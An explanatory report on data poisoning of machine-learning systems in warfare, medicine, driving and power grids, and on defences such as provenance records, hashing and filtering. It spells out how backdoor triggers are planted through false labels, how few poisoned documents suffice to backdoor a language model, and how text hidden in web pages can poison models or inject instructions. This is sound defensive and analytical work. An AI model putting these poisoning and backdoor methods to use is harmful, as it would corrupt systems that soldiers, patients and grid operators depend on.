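Suppose an army collects 100,000 pictures of vehicles. Of these, 2,000 show a launcher, including 60 where it is under a particular type of camouflage net. A labeller paid by the enemy marks all 60 as "lorry". The false labels are 0.06% of the total, so an inspector who checks 500 pictures at random has a 74% chance (0.9994⁵⁰⁰) of seeing none of them. An inspector who does see one will probably take it for an honest mistake, because a launcher under a net looks much like a lorry.

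The developers set aside a tenth of the pictures for testing and train the model on the rest. The model learns to recognise launchers without the net from about 1,750 correctly labelled examples. It also learns to classify launchers under the net as lorries, so the net works as the trigger of a backdoor.

Testing does not reveal the problem, because the test pictures include about six of the falsely labelled launchers and the test counts "lorry" as the right answer for them. Even if the test labels were correct, the damage would look slight, because a model that finds 95% of the uncovered launchers and none of the covered ones still finds 0.97 × 95% = 92% of the total.

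When war begins, the enemy puts the net over every launcher, and the software's detection rate drops from 92% to almost zero. Filming the launchers for longer does not help, because the net causes the same error in every frame. Human checks do not help much either if, as in the scenario that RAND's Zhang and colleagues used, analysts have time to review only the objects that the software reports. They would catch false alarms but never see the launchers that the software missed.

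The commander has to decide whether to send helicopters through a valley, and thinks there is a 30% chance that it hides a launcher. The software reports nothing. If it finds 92% of launchers and raises no false alarms, the chance that one is there falls to:

0.30 × 0.08 / (0.30 × 0.08 + 0.70) ≈ 3.3%

But the software would also have reported nothing if a covered launcher had been there, so its report doesn't change the 30% chance that one is. The commander is accepting nine times the calculated risk.

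IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that failures in such software can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person remains formally in control. Pfaff (2026) therefore proposes, in *Fighting with Data*, to judge people, data, models and institutions together. In the example, the army could have found the fault by having analysts watch some of the video in which the software found nothing.

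An honest labeller could have caused the same failure by mistaking all 60 launchers for lorries, but the enemy would not have known about the mistake and so would have had no special reason to put nets on all its launchers.

Poisoning logistics forecasts would do damage more slowly. Suppose a brigade uses an average of 100 fuel pumps a month, with a standard deviation of 10, and keeps 120 in stock. If demand follows a bell curve, it runs short in about one month in 44. If an attacker altered old maintenance records so that the forecast fell to 85 pumps, the brigade would stock only 105 and run short in nearly one month in three.

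Hershkovitz points out that such failures look like the ordinary drift of an ageing model. In peacetime, though, supply officers could catch this one fairly quickly, because they learn each month how many pumps the brigade used. After four months the average error would be three times what chance normally produces. In wartime the error would be harder to detect, since demand changes suddenly for many other reasons. Operators of a target-recognition system get no comparable record of the vehicles it misses.

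### Data corruption as a military strategy

Bresnick and Probasco (2026), in *The Data Is the Target*, argue that the growing use of AI to analyse large amounts of data creates an opportunity to corrupt data as a military strategy. They note that the United States has used the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions and other tasks in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting advanced decision-support systems. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. Many countries therefore have reason both to corrupt their enemies' data and to protect their own systems. Bresnick and Probasco add that the strategy could profoundly affect civilian uses of data.

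According to Hershkovitz's April 2026 memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, poisoned image or radar data could make software miss enemy forces or mistake friendly ones for targets. Poisoning could also teach malware detectors to ignore an attacker's tools. An adversary could do this without breaking into a secret network, because defence agencies often fine-tune public models, which could already be poisoned.

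Hershkovitz is especially worried about space, where he sees no easy way to check a classifier's answers and thinks a poisoned classifier could mislead analysts for months. His argument is less convincing for large satellites, which several governments and companies track independently, than for small or new objects.

He also stresses that the effects of poisoning can stay hidden until a trigger appears. The trigger could be a pattern on enemy vehicles or a type of radio interference that occurs only in war, so no peacetime test would contain it. A government cannot deter an attack it has not noticed, and when the system fails in a crisis, the failure may look accidental.

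The attacker also faces uncertainty, which the memorandum barely covers. Someone who poisoned a dataset years ago usually cannot check whether the army used it, or whether later training weakened the backdoor. In the experiments with command-line agents, the same attack worked far better in some training runs than in others. A general who planned an offensive around such a weapon would be taking a large risk, although an attack that takes few resources may be worth trying anyway.

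In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Aaron Conti argues that the United States should covertly poison the training data of its adversaries' military systems to gain a decisive advantage. The article was published by the Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at the US military academy. According to the institute's later *Year Ahead 2026*, however, poisoned data rarely stays inside one military system, because civilian and military users share and reuse datasets. Data poisoned to disrupt an enemy's targeting software could therefore end up in civilian infrastructure or humanitarian systems. It could also affect the country that planted it, if that country's developers use the same public sources.

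### Poisoning, decoys and false inputs

Armies deceived one another's sensors long before machine learning. During the Vietnam War, American computers processed signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos to find North Vietnamese supply columns. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the project as mildly successful at best and "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". The enemy could do this without changing the computers or their stored data.

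Such tricks and data poisoning happen at different times and need different fixes, though writers on military AI often treat them as a single threat.

| Method | When the attacker acts | Example | How defenders can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | False labels on launchers under a net | Find the bad data and retrain the model |
| Decoy or disguise | While the system is in use | A dummy tank, or a pattern that confuses software | Use another sensor, or train on pictures of the trick |
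| False input | While the system is in use | A faked video of an attack | Check where the video came from |

CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* describes a hypothetical case in which officials watch an AI system confirm, perhaps from faked material, that an enemy has broken a ceasefire. Even if the material is fake, the model may be working exactly as its developers intended.

Hershkovitz blurs this distinction when he uses a well-known experiment to illustrate how a simple trigger can activate latent poisoning. Researchers put small stickers on a stop sign, and a vision model took it for a speed-limit sign. Nobody had poisoned the model. The researchers had calculated a sticker pattern that exploited the model's ordinary weaknesses, so the experiment is evidence about disguise.

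A decoy can later poison a model's training data. If drones film a dummy tank and a labeller marks it as real, the next version of the model is trained on the wrong label. An enemy who sets up hundreds of dummies might cause this without knowing anything about the other side's training data.

### RAND's doubts

Zhang and colleagues asked whether an enemy could realistically hide an important vehicle from American AI. They studied ways to deceive a system already in use and did not test poisoned training data. Co-author Andrew Lohn had warned about tampering with shared datasets and models a year earlier in *Poison in the Well*.

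The attacks worked very well on a computer. The team trained a simple classifier that correctly labelled 73% of small pictures of everyday objects, then calculated slight changes to the pictures that would confuse it. Accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about the model, and to 18% when the attacker knew neither the training data nor the model's design and had to practise on a substitute model. When the attacker had the real training data but not the design, accuracy fell to 16%. Keeping the data secret therefore gave little protection in this test, but Zhang and colleagues still recommend it because it forces an enemy to gather and label its own data.

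The attacks mostly failed outdoors. The team printed colourful patches designed to confuse the three models used to detect the Jeep. The patches had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but on the real Jeep they worked only while the drone flew below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Military aircraft operate much farther away, and the team estimated that a patch would have to be at least as large as a football field to work at that distance.

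A patch that works in 99% of frames would still not hide a moving vehicle for long. At 30 frames a second, it would fail on average once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for software to follow the vehicle.

Metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots on radar, did better at first. In a simulation, the radar model's score fell from 57% to 32% when the team placed one on each vehicle. After the team retrained the model on images with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%. Reflectors may also draw a human analyst's attention to the vehicle an enemy is trying to hide.

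Some of the simplest attacks worked best. A program that identified speakers in Mandarin recordings was right 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack designed for speech software reduced its accuracy to 70%. Adding static reduced it to 56%, and slightly lowering the sampling rate, which listeners did not notice, reduced it to 32%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from AI pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because older methods are often cheaper and more effective.

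Part of this scepticism applies to poisoning too. An enemy who can reach a military training set probably has access to the network around it, and could steal plans or shut down computers instead. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that ordinary hacking of AI systems is often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, which may fail in real conditions.

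The practical obstacles that made the patches fail do not protect against poisoning. A patch has to stay visible from a distance and work from every angle, whereas a false label only has to be in the dataset. In the launcher example, the error occurs in every frame, so the 3.3-second calculation does not apply. Retraining worked against the reflectors because the team knew what to put in the new data. An army that does not know which labels are false could retrain on the same data and get the same fault.

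Zhang and colleagues also recommend comparing several kinds of sensor, since a printed pattern that fools a camera does not fool radar. This helps against poisoning of one sensor's data, but much less if the same team labels both the photographs and the radar images, or if developers copy labels from one set to the other.

### No public case in a fielded system

Nobody has publicly documented the poisoning of a military AI system in operational use. None of Hershkovitz's four prominent cases involves such a system. Swanson said in 2024, "I don't think our data is poisoned now". In July 2026, an opinion piece in Breaking Defense said it was unclear whether the Pentagon had encountered poisoning in its own systems. It criticized the department for paying for tools to detect faked images and recordings while neglecting the poisoning of the models its analysts rely on.

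The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. An army that found a poisoned model in a weapon would have good reasons to keep it secret, and one whose weapon has a dormant backdoor might not have found it. Outsiders know little about how these systems perform even without an attack. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, November 2026) lists what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. Still, without known cases, estimates of the danger rest on laboratory experiments and on what enemies would like to do.

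### Remedies for armed forces

Swanson proposed training models on verified military data inside secure government networks. Khlaaf and colleagues similarly suggest that armed forces may need to insulate their systems from commercial foundation models altogether. This is realistic for software that recognises vehicles, because a government can own all the images and employ the people who label them.

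Training only on verified data is much harder for language models. A million verified documents of 1,500 words each would hold about two billion tokens, which by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model with 100 million parameters. Llama 3's smallest version has 80 times as many. An army that wants a capable language model therefore has to accept text it did not choose, at least for pretraining. It can still restrict the model's use, for instance by allowing it to summarise reports but not to select targets.

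Government ownership can also be partial. Open DAGIR, a programme the Pentagon's digital and AI office began in 2024, lets companies connect their tools to government-owned data while keeping the rights to their software. The European fighter programme that includes Germany requires contractors working with the German forces to supply operational data through a central platform.

Better contracts can secure rights to training data before a ministry becomes dependent on one supplier. To investigate a suspected poisoning, a government would need the original recordings, the labels, and a record of who made each label. To replace the supplier, it would also need them in a format that a competitor could use. A company will probably charge more if it has to hand these over. The government must also be able to use what it receives, and the Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has sharply cut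 its central work on testing major weapons and assessing the danger to civilians.

Testing has limits. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a report on the US Air Force, recommends attacking the AI component of a system during tests, but describes strong computer security as the first defence against many, probably most, such attacks. Swanson said the Army had asked about a hundred companies how to build a secure process for training and updating models, and had received few answers.

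Armed forces therefore also need to practise with AI that has gone wrong. Hershkovitz recommends exercises in which the AI's output is plausible but unreliable, and procedures for continuing when nobody is sure whether to trust it. Organisers could, for example, secretly remove all launchers of one type from the software's reports and measure how long the staff take to notice. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson from radar and jamming in the Second World War, when both sides' equipment kept failing and the side that replaced it faster gained the advantage. They estimate that armed forces need days or weeks to develop a countermeasure and hours to distribute new software. How soon they detect the attack depends largely on luck and on how often somebody checks.

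Regular checks can make finding the software's mistakes depend less on luck. Suppose drones film covered launchers 50 times a day and the software misses every one. If analysts watch a random 2% of the video in which the software found nothing, and recognise any launcher they see, they have a 64% chance of finding one on the first day (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and a 95% chance within three days. These checks would take up analysts' time, which the software was meant to save.

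Such exercises can also make soldiers too suspicious. Hershkovitz warns that when commanders doubt their systems, operations slow down and the enemy gains the initiative. An enemy could exploit this by falsely claiming to have poisoned the data. An army that has recently checked its data and practised working without the software would find such a claim easier to ignore.

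## Medicine, vehicles and power grids

Hospitals, car makers and grid operators also depend on scarce data, some of it from outsiders, and errors in their models can injure people. Unlike armed forces, they often let independent researchers publish evaluations of their models, so there is much better evidence about accidental failures than there is for weapons. Evidence about poisoning still comes from experiments.

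### False medical text in a language model

In January 2025 *Nature Medicine* published an experiment by Alber and colleagues on how medical misinformation in training data affects language models. They chose 60 medical topics in the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that the Pile mentions each topic more than 200,000 times on average. Replacing half a percent of those mentions therefore takes an average of at least 1,000 false ones per topic. The team used an AI model to write the misinformation and trained language models on the altered collection. These models were far more likely to repeat the false claims. They also gave more harmful answers about medical topics that the attack had not targeted.

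The team then looked for the smallest amount of poisoned text that still worked. When it replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, harmful answers rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. That review calls the attack cheap and technically simple, but the team put the text straight into its own copy of the data, so the text never had to get past a crawler or a filter. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, says one way an attacker could plant such text is to hide an article in the invisible code of a web page, such as a made-up study claiming that surgeons can safely open a skull without anaesthetic.

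The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests. This is unsurprising, because such tests cover only a small part of medicine. If the planted claims affect five questions on a 1,000-question exam, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point. For a model that scores around 70%, the random choice of questions alone moves the result by about 1.4 points. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o also kept similar scores on three medical tests after fine-tuning on poisoned data.

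Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking the answers instead of the model. Their software compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease, and flags claims that the graph does not support. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content in a simulation. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%, which implies that about 80% of the alarms were correct. A larger share of alarms would be false in a hospital where harmful answers were rarer than in the simulation.

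The method works with any model and runs on ordinary computers, but it doesn't repair the poisoned model. It also needs an up-to-date graph, since a true statement about a newly approved drug may otherwise look unsupported. Some medical tools look up documents while answering. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, instructions an attacker hides in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing danger to these tools than poisoned training data.

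### The warfarin experiment

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but the right dose varies widely between patients, and too much can cause dangerous bleeding. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) used a public dataset of 5,700 patients to study models that predict the dose from a patient's genes, background and other medicines. The models were forms of linear regression, which multiplies each factor by a weight and adds the results. Training chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error, so a record with ten times the usual error counts a hundred times as much. An attacker can exploit this by adding invented patients to the training data, with details and doses chosen to distort the weights as much as possible.

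When poisoned data made up 20% of the training set, one common model's predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and at least 359% for a tenth of them. A 139% increase would raise the median dose of 30 milligrams a week to about 72 milligrams. With 8% poisoned data, the median change was 75%.

The experiment used a copy of the data, and no patient took a dose recommended by a poisoned model. Hershkovitz cites it as proof that small changes to biomedical data can misdirect clinical models, but a fifth of the data is not a small change. A follow-up, *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020), tested a more realistic attack. The warfarin data came from 59 contributors, who supplied 1.7% each on average. The researchers added 2% poisoned data, about as much as one dishonest contributor could, and the typical model's error rose by 29%.

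*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes eight hypothetical ways such an attack might happen in a hospital. In one, an employee slips 250 altered scans into a collection of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. Doctors might mistake the errors for existing inequalities in medical care. In another, people posing as patients visit clinics with scripted symptoms, and software that takes notes for the doctors writes the false histories into the medical records. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to discover an attack, partly because privacy law limits how far they can compare patients' records.

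### Rare diseases and unfamiliar hospitals

Privacy law also makes medical data scarce. The American health privacy law HIPAA and Europe's GDPR restrict the sharing of patients' records, and hospitals that leak them risk large fines and damage to their reputations. Many hospitals therefore prefer not to share them at all, as *Privacy-Preserving Framework for Multi-Institutional Medical Time-Series Analysis via Homomorphic Encryption* explains.

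Even if hospitals shared all their records, there would be few examples of each rare disease. More than 350 million people have one of about 7,000 rare diseases, according to *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research*. That averages 50,000 patients per disease, spread across the world's hospitals, and many diseases have far fewer. Patients wait six years on average for a correct diagnosis, so a hospital's records may list someone for years as not having the disease, and a model trained on those records learns the error. Tests of the models are small too. *Centering the marginalized* cites a program that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Its ten best guesses included the right syndrome 91% of the time, in a test with 502 photographs for 92 syndromes, or about 5.5 each on average.

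For common diseases, the problem is instead that the data come from few places. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* reports that 70 to 90% of the American patient groups used to train clinical models come from New York, California and Massachusetts. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* looked at studies of well-developed medical AI around the world and found no patient group from a low-income country.

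The best-measured consequence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. In 2018 Epic, an American company whose software stores more than 325 million patient records, released a model that warns of sepsis. It trained the model on data from a few hospitals, and hundreds of others then adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's figures with those from independent studies. It used AUROC, the probability that the model scores a patient with the condition higher than a patient without it. A perfect model reaches 1, and a coin flip gives 0.5.

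| Sepsis model, first version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Epic's own figures, three sites | 0.76–0.83 |
| Independent studies combined, 922,754 patients | 0.65 |
| Best hospitals in those studies | 0.72 |
| Worst hospital in those studies | 0.54 |

At the University of Michigan, 6.6% of patients developed sepsis. The model caught 33% of these and raised false alarms for 17% of the others. Among 1,000 patients, that means 22 correct warnings, 44 missed cases and about 160 false alarms.

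Unfamiliar patients were only one cause. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, note that the first version used antibiotic orders as a warning sign, although doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection. In a second version, Epic removed such faults, changed the type of model and let each hospital fine-tune it on its own records. At four health systems, the second version scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the first scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Because Epic made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the local data contributed.

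The hospitals still differed a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one had to set the alarm threshold at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37, and between 74% and 87% of the alarms were false. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Some models still work when they are used at new hospitals. Epic's index for predicting which patients will get worse scored 0.79 in independent studies, almost the same as the company's figure of 0.80. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that intensive-care models lost less accuracy at new sites than earlier studies had suggested. It also warns that AUROC can hide a drop in performance. In one sepsis competition, the AUROC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a score that rewarded timely warnings, the models did worse there than making no predictions.

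### Dangerous moments in recorded driving

Car makers can easily record ordinary driving, but self-driving cars most need examples of rare situations. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, searched 6.4 million miles of its recordings for unusual situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter rider falling in front of the car (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*). Software picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one mile in every 3,000 searched.

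Most of these moments were not crashes, which are rarer still. If a type of accident happens once in 10 million miles, 6.4 million miles of driving have a 53% chance of containing no example of it (e^−0.64 = 0.53). Collecting 1,000 examples would take about 10 billion miles. More driving is inefficient because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) explains, each additional hour mostly adds scenes that the developer already has. Developers cannot safely stage most accidents with real people, and *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that computer-generated dangerous scenes may be physically implausible.

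A lack of dangerous scenes also makes the tests too easy. Xu and colleagues cite research on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, in which a program that simply continued the car's previous motion did well without using the camera images. This approach works on an empty straight road, but it would fail if someone stepped in front of the car.

A car's recording of an emergency shows only what one driver did, and another response might have been as good or better. Xu and colleagues therefore had experts rate three possible paths, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each selected moment in part of their dataset. Rating paths this way requires expert judgment, which is scarce, as is footage of emergencies.

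Roadworks are common, but each site has its own mix of cones, faded lines and temporary lanes, sometimes in fog or rain, so any one combination is rare. *Dash2Sim* lists public failures of commercial self-driving cars at roadworks from 2022 to 2026, including collisions and cars that merged into oncoming traffic.

### When a power forecast is wrong

Grid operators must match electricity supply to demand at every moment, so they forecast demand to decide which power stations to run. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning as a way to make these forecasts more accurate. A forecast that is too high wastes fuel and money, while one that is too low may force the operator to cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid from failing.

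*Data Poisoning* (Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study in which researchers altered past records of demand, temperature or both. The poisoned data distorted the forecasts in all three cases, even with software in place to detect tampering. The review also found far more research on false inputs to finished models than on poisoning, because most researchers assumed that training was secure.

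Forecasts also go wrong without any attacker through drift, as the world gradually stops resembling the training data. Demand is now changing quickly. EEPower's *NERC warns AI data centers threaten grid reliability* reports that North America's summer peak may grow by more than 224 gigawatts in ten years, and that more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load has dropped off the grid within seconds.

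Electricity demand could turn out 4% higher than forecast because of new data centres, or because an attacker had lowered the demand figures in the training data by about 4%. Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* summarises official guidance that lists these as separate risks, drift and poisoning. But they can look identical in the control room, because the meters show the operator only the size of the error, which is the same in both cases.

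A careful attacker would make the error appear only when it would do harm. Suppose demand on a grid reaches 50,000 megawatts on very hot days, and forecasts normally have a standard error of 2.5%. The attacker alters only the records of such days, so that the forecast comes out 4% too low. The shortfall is 2,000 megawatts, more than a large nuclear reactor produces. On the first hot day, the operator sees an error 1.6 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in the same direction about 5% of the time. After five hot days, the average error is 3.6 times the standard error for a five-day average, so the operator can be fairly sure that something is wrong. By then a blackout may already have happened, and a heatwave with many new air conditioners could still plausibly explain the errors.

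Operators usually handle drift by retraining on recent data. This also removes old poison, provided the recent data are clean and replace the altered records. If the attacker still controls a source, such as a temperature feed, the new model learns the same error. Software that searches for odd data points may not help. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) explains that false points that form a consistent pattern do not stand out as errors. They can trigger a false alarm about drift or stop a model from adapting to a real change. Operators can tell drift from poisoning most directly by comparing the training data with original meter readings that the attacker could not reach, because real growth appears in both.

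### What each field can check

| Field | Tests before use | Regulators | Physical limits | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Controlled trials are possible | Review many devices, but rarely require tests against poisoning | Ceilings on doses | Days for a blood test, years for a missed tumour |
| Vehicles | Test tracks and simulators | Can stop a fleet after a crash | The car can brake | Recordings of crashes and near misses |
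| Power grids | Trials on past days | Require spare capacity | Supply must match demand | Actual demand, almost at once |
| Armed forces | Exercises | Few outside the military | Few | Often none for a missed target |

Medicine has the advantage of controlled trials, in which researchers randomly choose which patients get the new tool. A trial can reveal harm whatever its cause, though it can miss a backdoor if the trigger never occurs during the trial. Hospitals often test much less thoroughly. Wong and colleagues write that many start using sepsis models without even testing them on their own patients.

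Self-driving cars are hard to test by counting deaths because deaths are rare. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. Companies can learn sooner from minor collisions and sudden braking, which are much more common.

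Later measurements are most useful for finding a model's errors when acting on its advice does not hide them. If a forecast of electricity demand is too low, meters still record the true demand unless the operator cuts customers off. Patients on warfarin have regular tests of how quickly their blood clots, so a doctor would probably notice a badly wrong dose, though perhaps not before the patient bled. Sepsis alarms are harder to check. If an alarm leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the record looks just like a false alarm. Retraining the model on such records teaches it not to raise alarms for patients like those it helped.

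Physical limits stop large errors but not small ones. Dosing software with a sensible ceiling would reject most of the extreme doses in the warfarin experiment, but few of the errors that one dishonest contributor could cause. Most grids must have enough spare capacity to keep running after any single component fails, and that capacity can also absorb a moderate forecasting error. Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, study models that decide how much each power station should produce, and judge them partly by whether their plans are physically possible. An operator can reject a plan that would overload a power line without knowing about the training data. Such checks would not reject a demand forecast that is 4% too low, because that forecast would be correct on a slightly cooler day.

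## Tracing, verifying and filtering training data

Dose ceilings and spare generating capacity limit the harm after a model has learned from bad data. Developers can also try to keep such data out of training by recording where each item came from, checking that nobody has altered it since, and filtering out whatever looks wrong. These methods work well against tampering with stored files, but much less well against text that was false when first published.

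### Hashes, signatures and provenance records

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. A toy version numbers the letters from a = 1 to z = 26 and starts with a total of zero. For each letter, it multiplies the total by 31, adds the letter's number, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The label "tank" gives 23 and "truck" gives 195, so anyone who had written down 23 would notice if "tank" were changed to "truck". A forger could easily find another word that gives 23, because this method has only 997 possible codes. SHA-256, a widely used standard, has about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

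Suppose a labeller called Ana marks picture 417 as "launcher", and the army she works for stores a hash of her file. If an intruder later changes the label to "lorry", the file no longer matches the hash. The intruder could replace the stored hash as well, so Ana also signs it. Her software uses her private key to compute a digital signature from the hash, and anyone with her public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Without the private key, the intruder cannot sign the altered file in her name.

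But if Ana works for the enemy and typed "lorry" herself, the hash still matches and the signature is still valid. A hash can only be used to check whether a file has changed, so it can't detect an entry that was false from the start.

A provenance record also lists who took a picture, who labelled it, who cropped it and when. In a well-designed record, each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without changing every later one. The record is most useful after somebody has found a fault. In the earlier example of the camouflage net, a corrupt labeller hid 60 false labels among 100,000 pictures. If an analyst discovers one of them and the record shows that the same person labelled 2,000 pictures, the army has to recheck only those instead of all 100,000.

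| Check | What it proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone computed the hash | The file may have been false from the start |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key approved the file | The holder may be dishonest, or a thief may have the key |
| Provenance record | Nobody has rewritten the recorded history | People may have left steps out or lied about them |

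Hashing a training dataset takes little computation. The 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro take up about 130 terabytes, which one processor core could hash in a day and a half at a gigabyte per second. A person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 800,000 working years to read the same text and check whether it is true.

### Official advice from 2025

The most detailed official advice on these methods is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency published in May 2025 with the FBI, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, Britain and New Zealand. It recommends a signed provenance database that lets users add entries but not remove them undetected. Whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit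 everything.

The advice is strongest for datasets that consist of links, such as LAION's. Whoever compiles the list should attach a hash of each picture, and anyone who downloads a picture should discard it if its hash doesn't match. This defeats an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and swaps the pictures. It also discards harmless pictures, because a website that recompresses its pictures changes their hashes.

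For Wikipedia, the agencies suggest copying articles in random order, or freezing edits long enough to review them before taking a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues found that about 32% of reversals took more than an hour, so even a one-hour review would let volunteers undo most of the vandalism they eventually catch. The agencies concede that reviewers may miss subtle edits.

Ordinary web crawls are harder to protect, because there is no trusted original to hash and honest owners constantly change their pages. The NSA and its partners recommend relying on consensus. For example, a developer might trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would stop a lone attacker without many sites, but not the Pravda network, which has more than 190. The agencies say that organisations without the resources for proper checks should not use web-crawled datasets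 at all until some system for establishing trust exists.

Two other recommendations look weaker now than they did in 2025. One is to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data, and Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. The other is to suspect drift when a model gets worse gradually and an attack when it gets worse abruptly. But an attacker can poison data a little at a time, and drift can be abrupt, as when a new data centre changes electricity demand overnight.

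Companies that buy a finished foundation model cannot hash its training data, so the agencies want the developer to certify that the data contained no known compromised material. A developer could honestly certify this without having looked for any.

### Knowing the supplier

In guidance from about 2022, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, described data as part of the supply chain and called it the "800 lb. Gorilla" of a machine learning system. It told buyers to find out where their data came from, how it had been collected and changed, and whether an adversary could have had access to it. Buyers of pretrained models were also told to ask who had had access to the model. The guidance warned that many organisations outsource this work without understanding the systems they deploy.

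*Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the Atlantic Council (Sherman, 2025), proposes a routine called "Know Your Supplier", based on the checks that banks make on customers and exporters make on buyers. A developer would look up who owns a supplier, where it is incorporated, and whether a foreign government could put pressure on it. Contracts would set minimum security standards, and independent auditors would check them. Developers could also ask for an "AI bill of materials", a list of a product's components.

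Some simple questions are easy to forget, such as whether a university's own researchers made a dataset on its website or whether anyone can upload files there.

Sherman argues that most risks to AI data are ordinary security risks with ordinary solutions, such as encryption and limits on who may open a file. The main exceptions he identifies are poisoning and backdoors. Encryption doesn't help if a developer copies a web page that was already poisoned. Sherman would require suppliers to explain how they filter their data, and companies that sell models to government agencies to explain how they test for backdoors.

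Checks on Mercor's owners would not have revealed the threat that led to its breach, because the attack came through a security scanner and then a free library. A bill of materials that listed the library would not have prevented the theft, but with one, Mercor's customers would have known within hours that they might be affected. Supplier checks also do little to guard against a dishonest worker at a respectable firm. Sherman acknowledges that many suppliers are opaque and that free datasets often have no clear chain of custody.

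### What filters remove

Filters work on the content of the data, whatever its origin. The simplest remove duplicates, which waste computing power and encourage a model to memorise them. Exact copies have the same hash. To find near-copies, software splits each page into overlapping runs of perhaps five words, then divides the number of runs that two pages share by the total number of distinct runs in the two pages. If each page has 100 runs and they share 80, the overlap is 80/120, or 67%. Comparing billions of pages in pairs this way would take too long, so the software puts all the runs on a page through several hash functions and keeps only the smallest code from each function. The share of these codes that match between two pages is a good estimate of their overlap.

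Removing duplicates reduces 250 pasted copies of a false story to one, but it fails if the attacker has a chatbot reword each copy. It can also conflict with the consensus method, so a developer who uses both has to count the copies before deleting them.

Quality filters begin with rules, such as rejecting pages that are very short or repetitive. Many developers then use a small classifier trained to distinguish pages they consider good, such as encyclopedia articles, from random web pages, and keep the pages that score above a threshold. This removes a lot of spam and would probably remove most documents full of gibberish. But the classifier scores pages on how they are written, so a page with false claims about a drug scores as well as an equally fluent page that is accurate.

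Filters for harmful content combine lists of banned websites and keywords, hashes of known illegal images, and classifiers trained to recognise material such as instructions for violence. A list of banned websites works well against a known propaganda network, as long as somebody keeps adding the network's new addresses.

### Why the filter has to be nearly perfect

Most filters exist to improve the average quality of a dataset, and for that purpose a filter that misses one bad page in ten is very useful. Against poisoning, only the number of documents that get through matters:

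documents left = documents that arrive × (1 − share caught)

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents had no effect, but 250 were enough to plant a backdoor. If a dataset contains 10,000 poisoned documents, a filter has to catch 99% of them to leave only 100. A filter that catches 97.5% leaves 250, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

| Poisoned documents that arrive | Left if the filter catches 90% | Left if it catches 99% | Left if it catches 99.9% |
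|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
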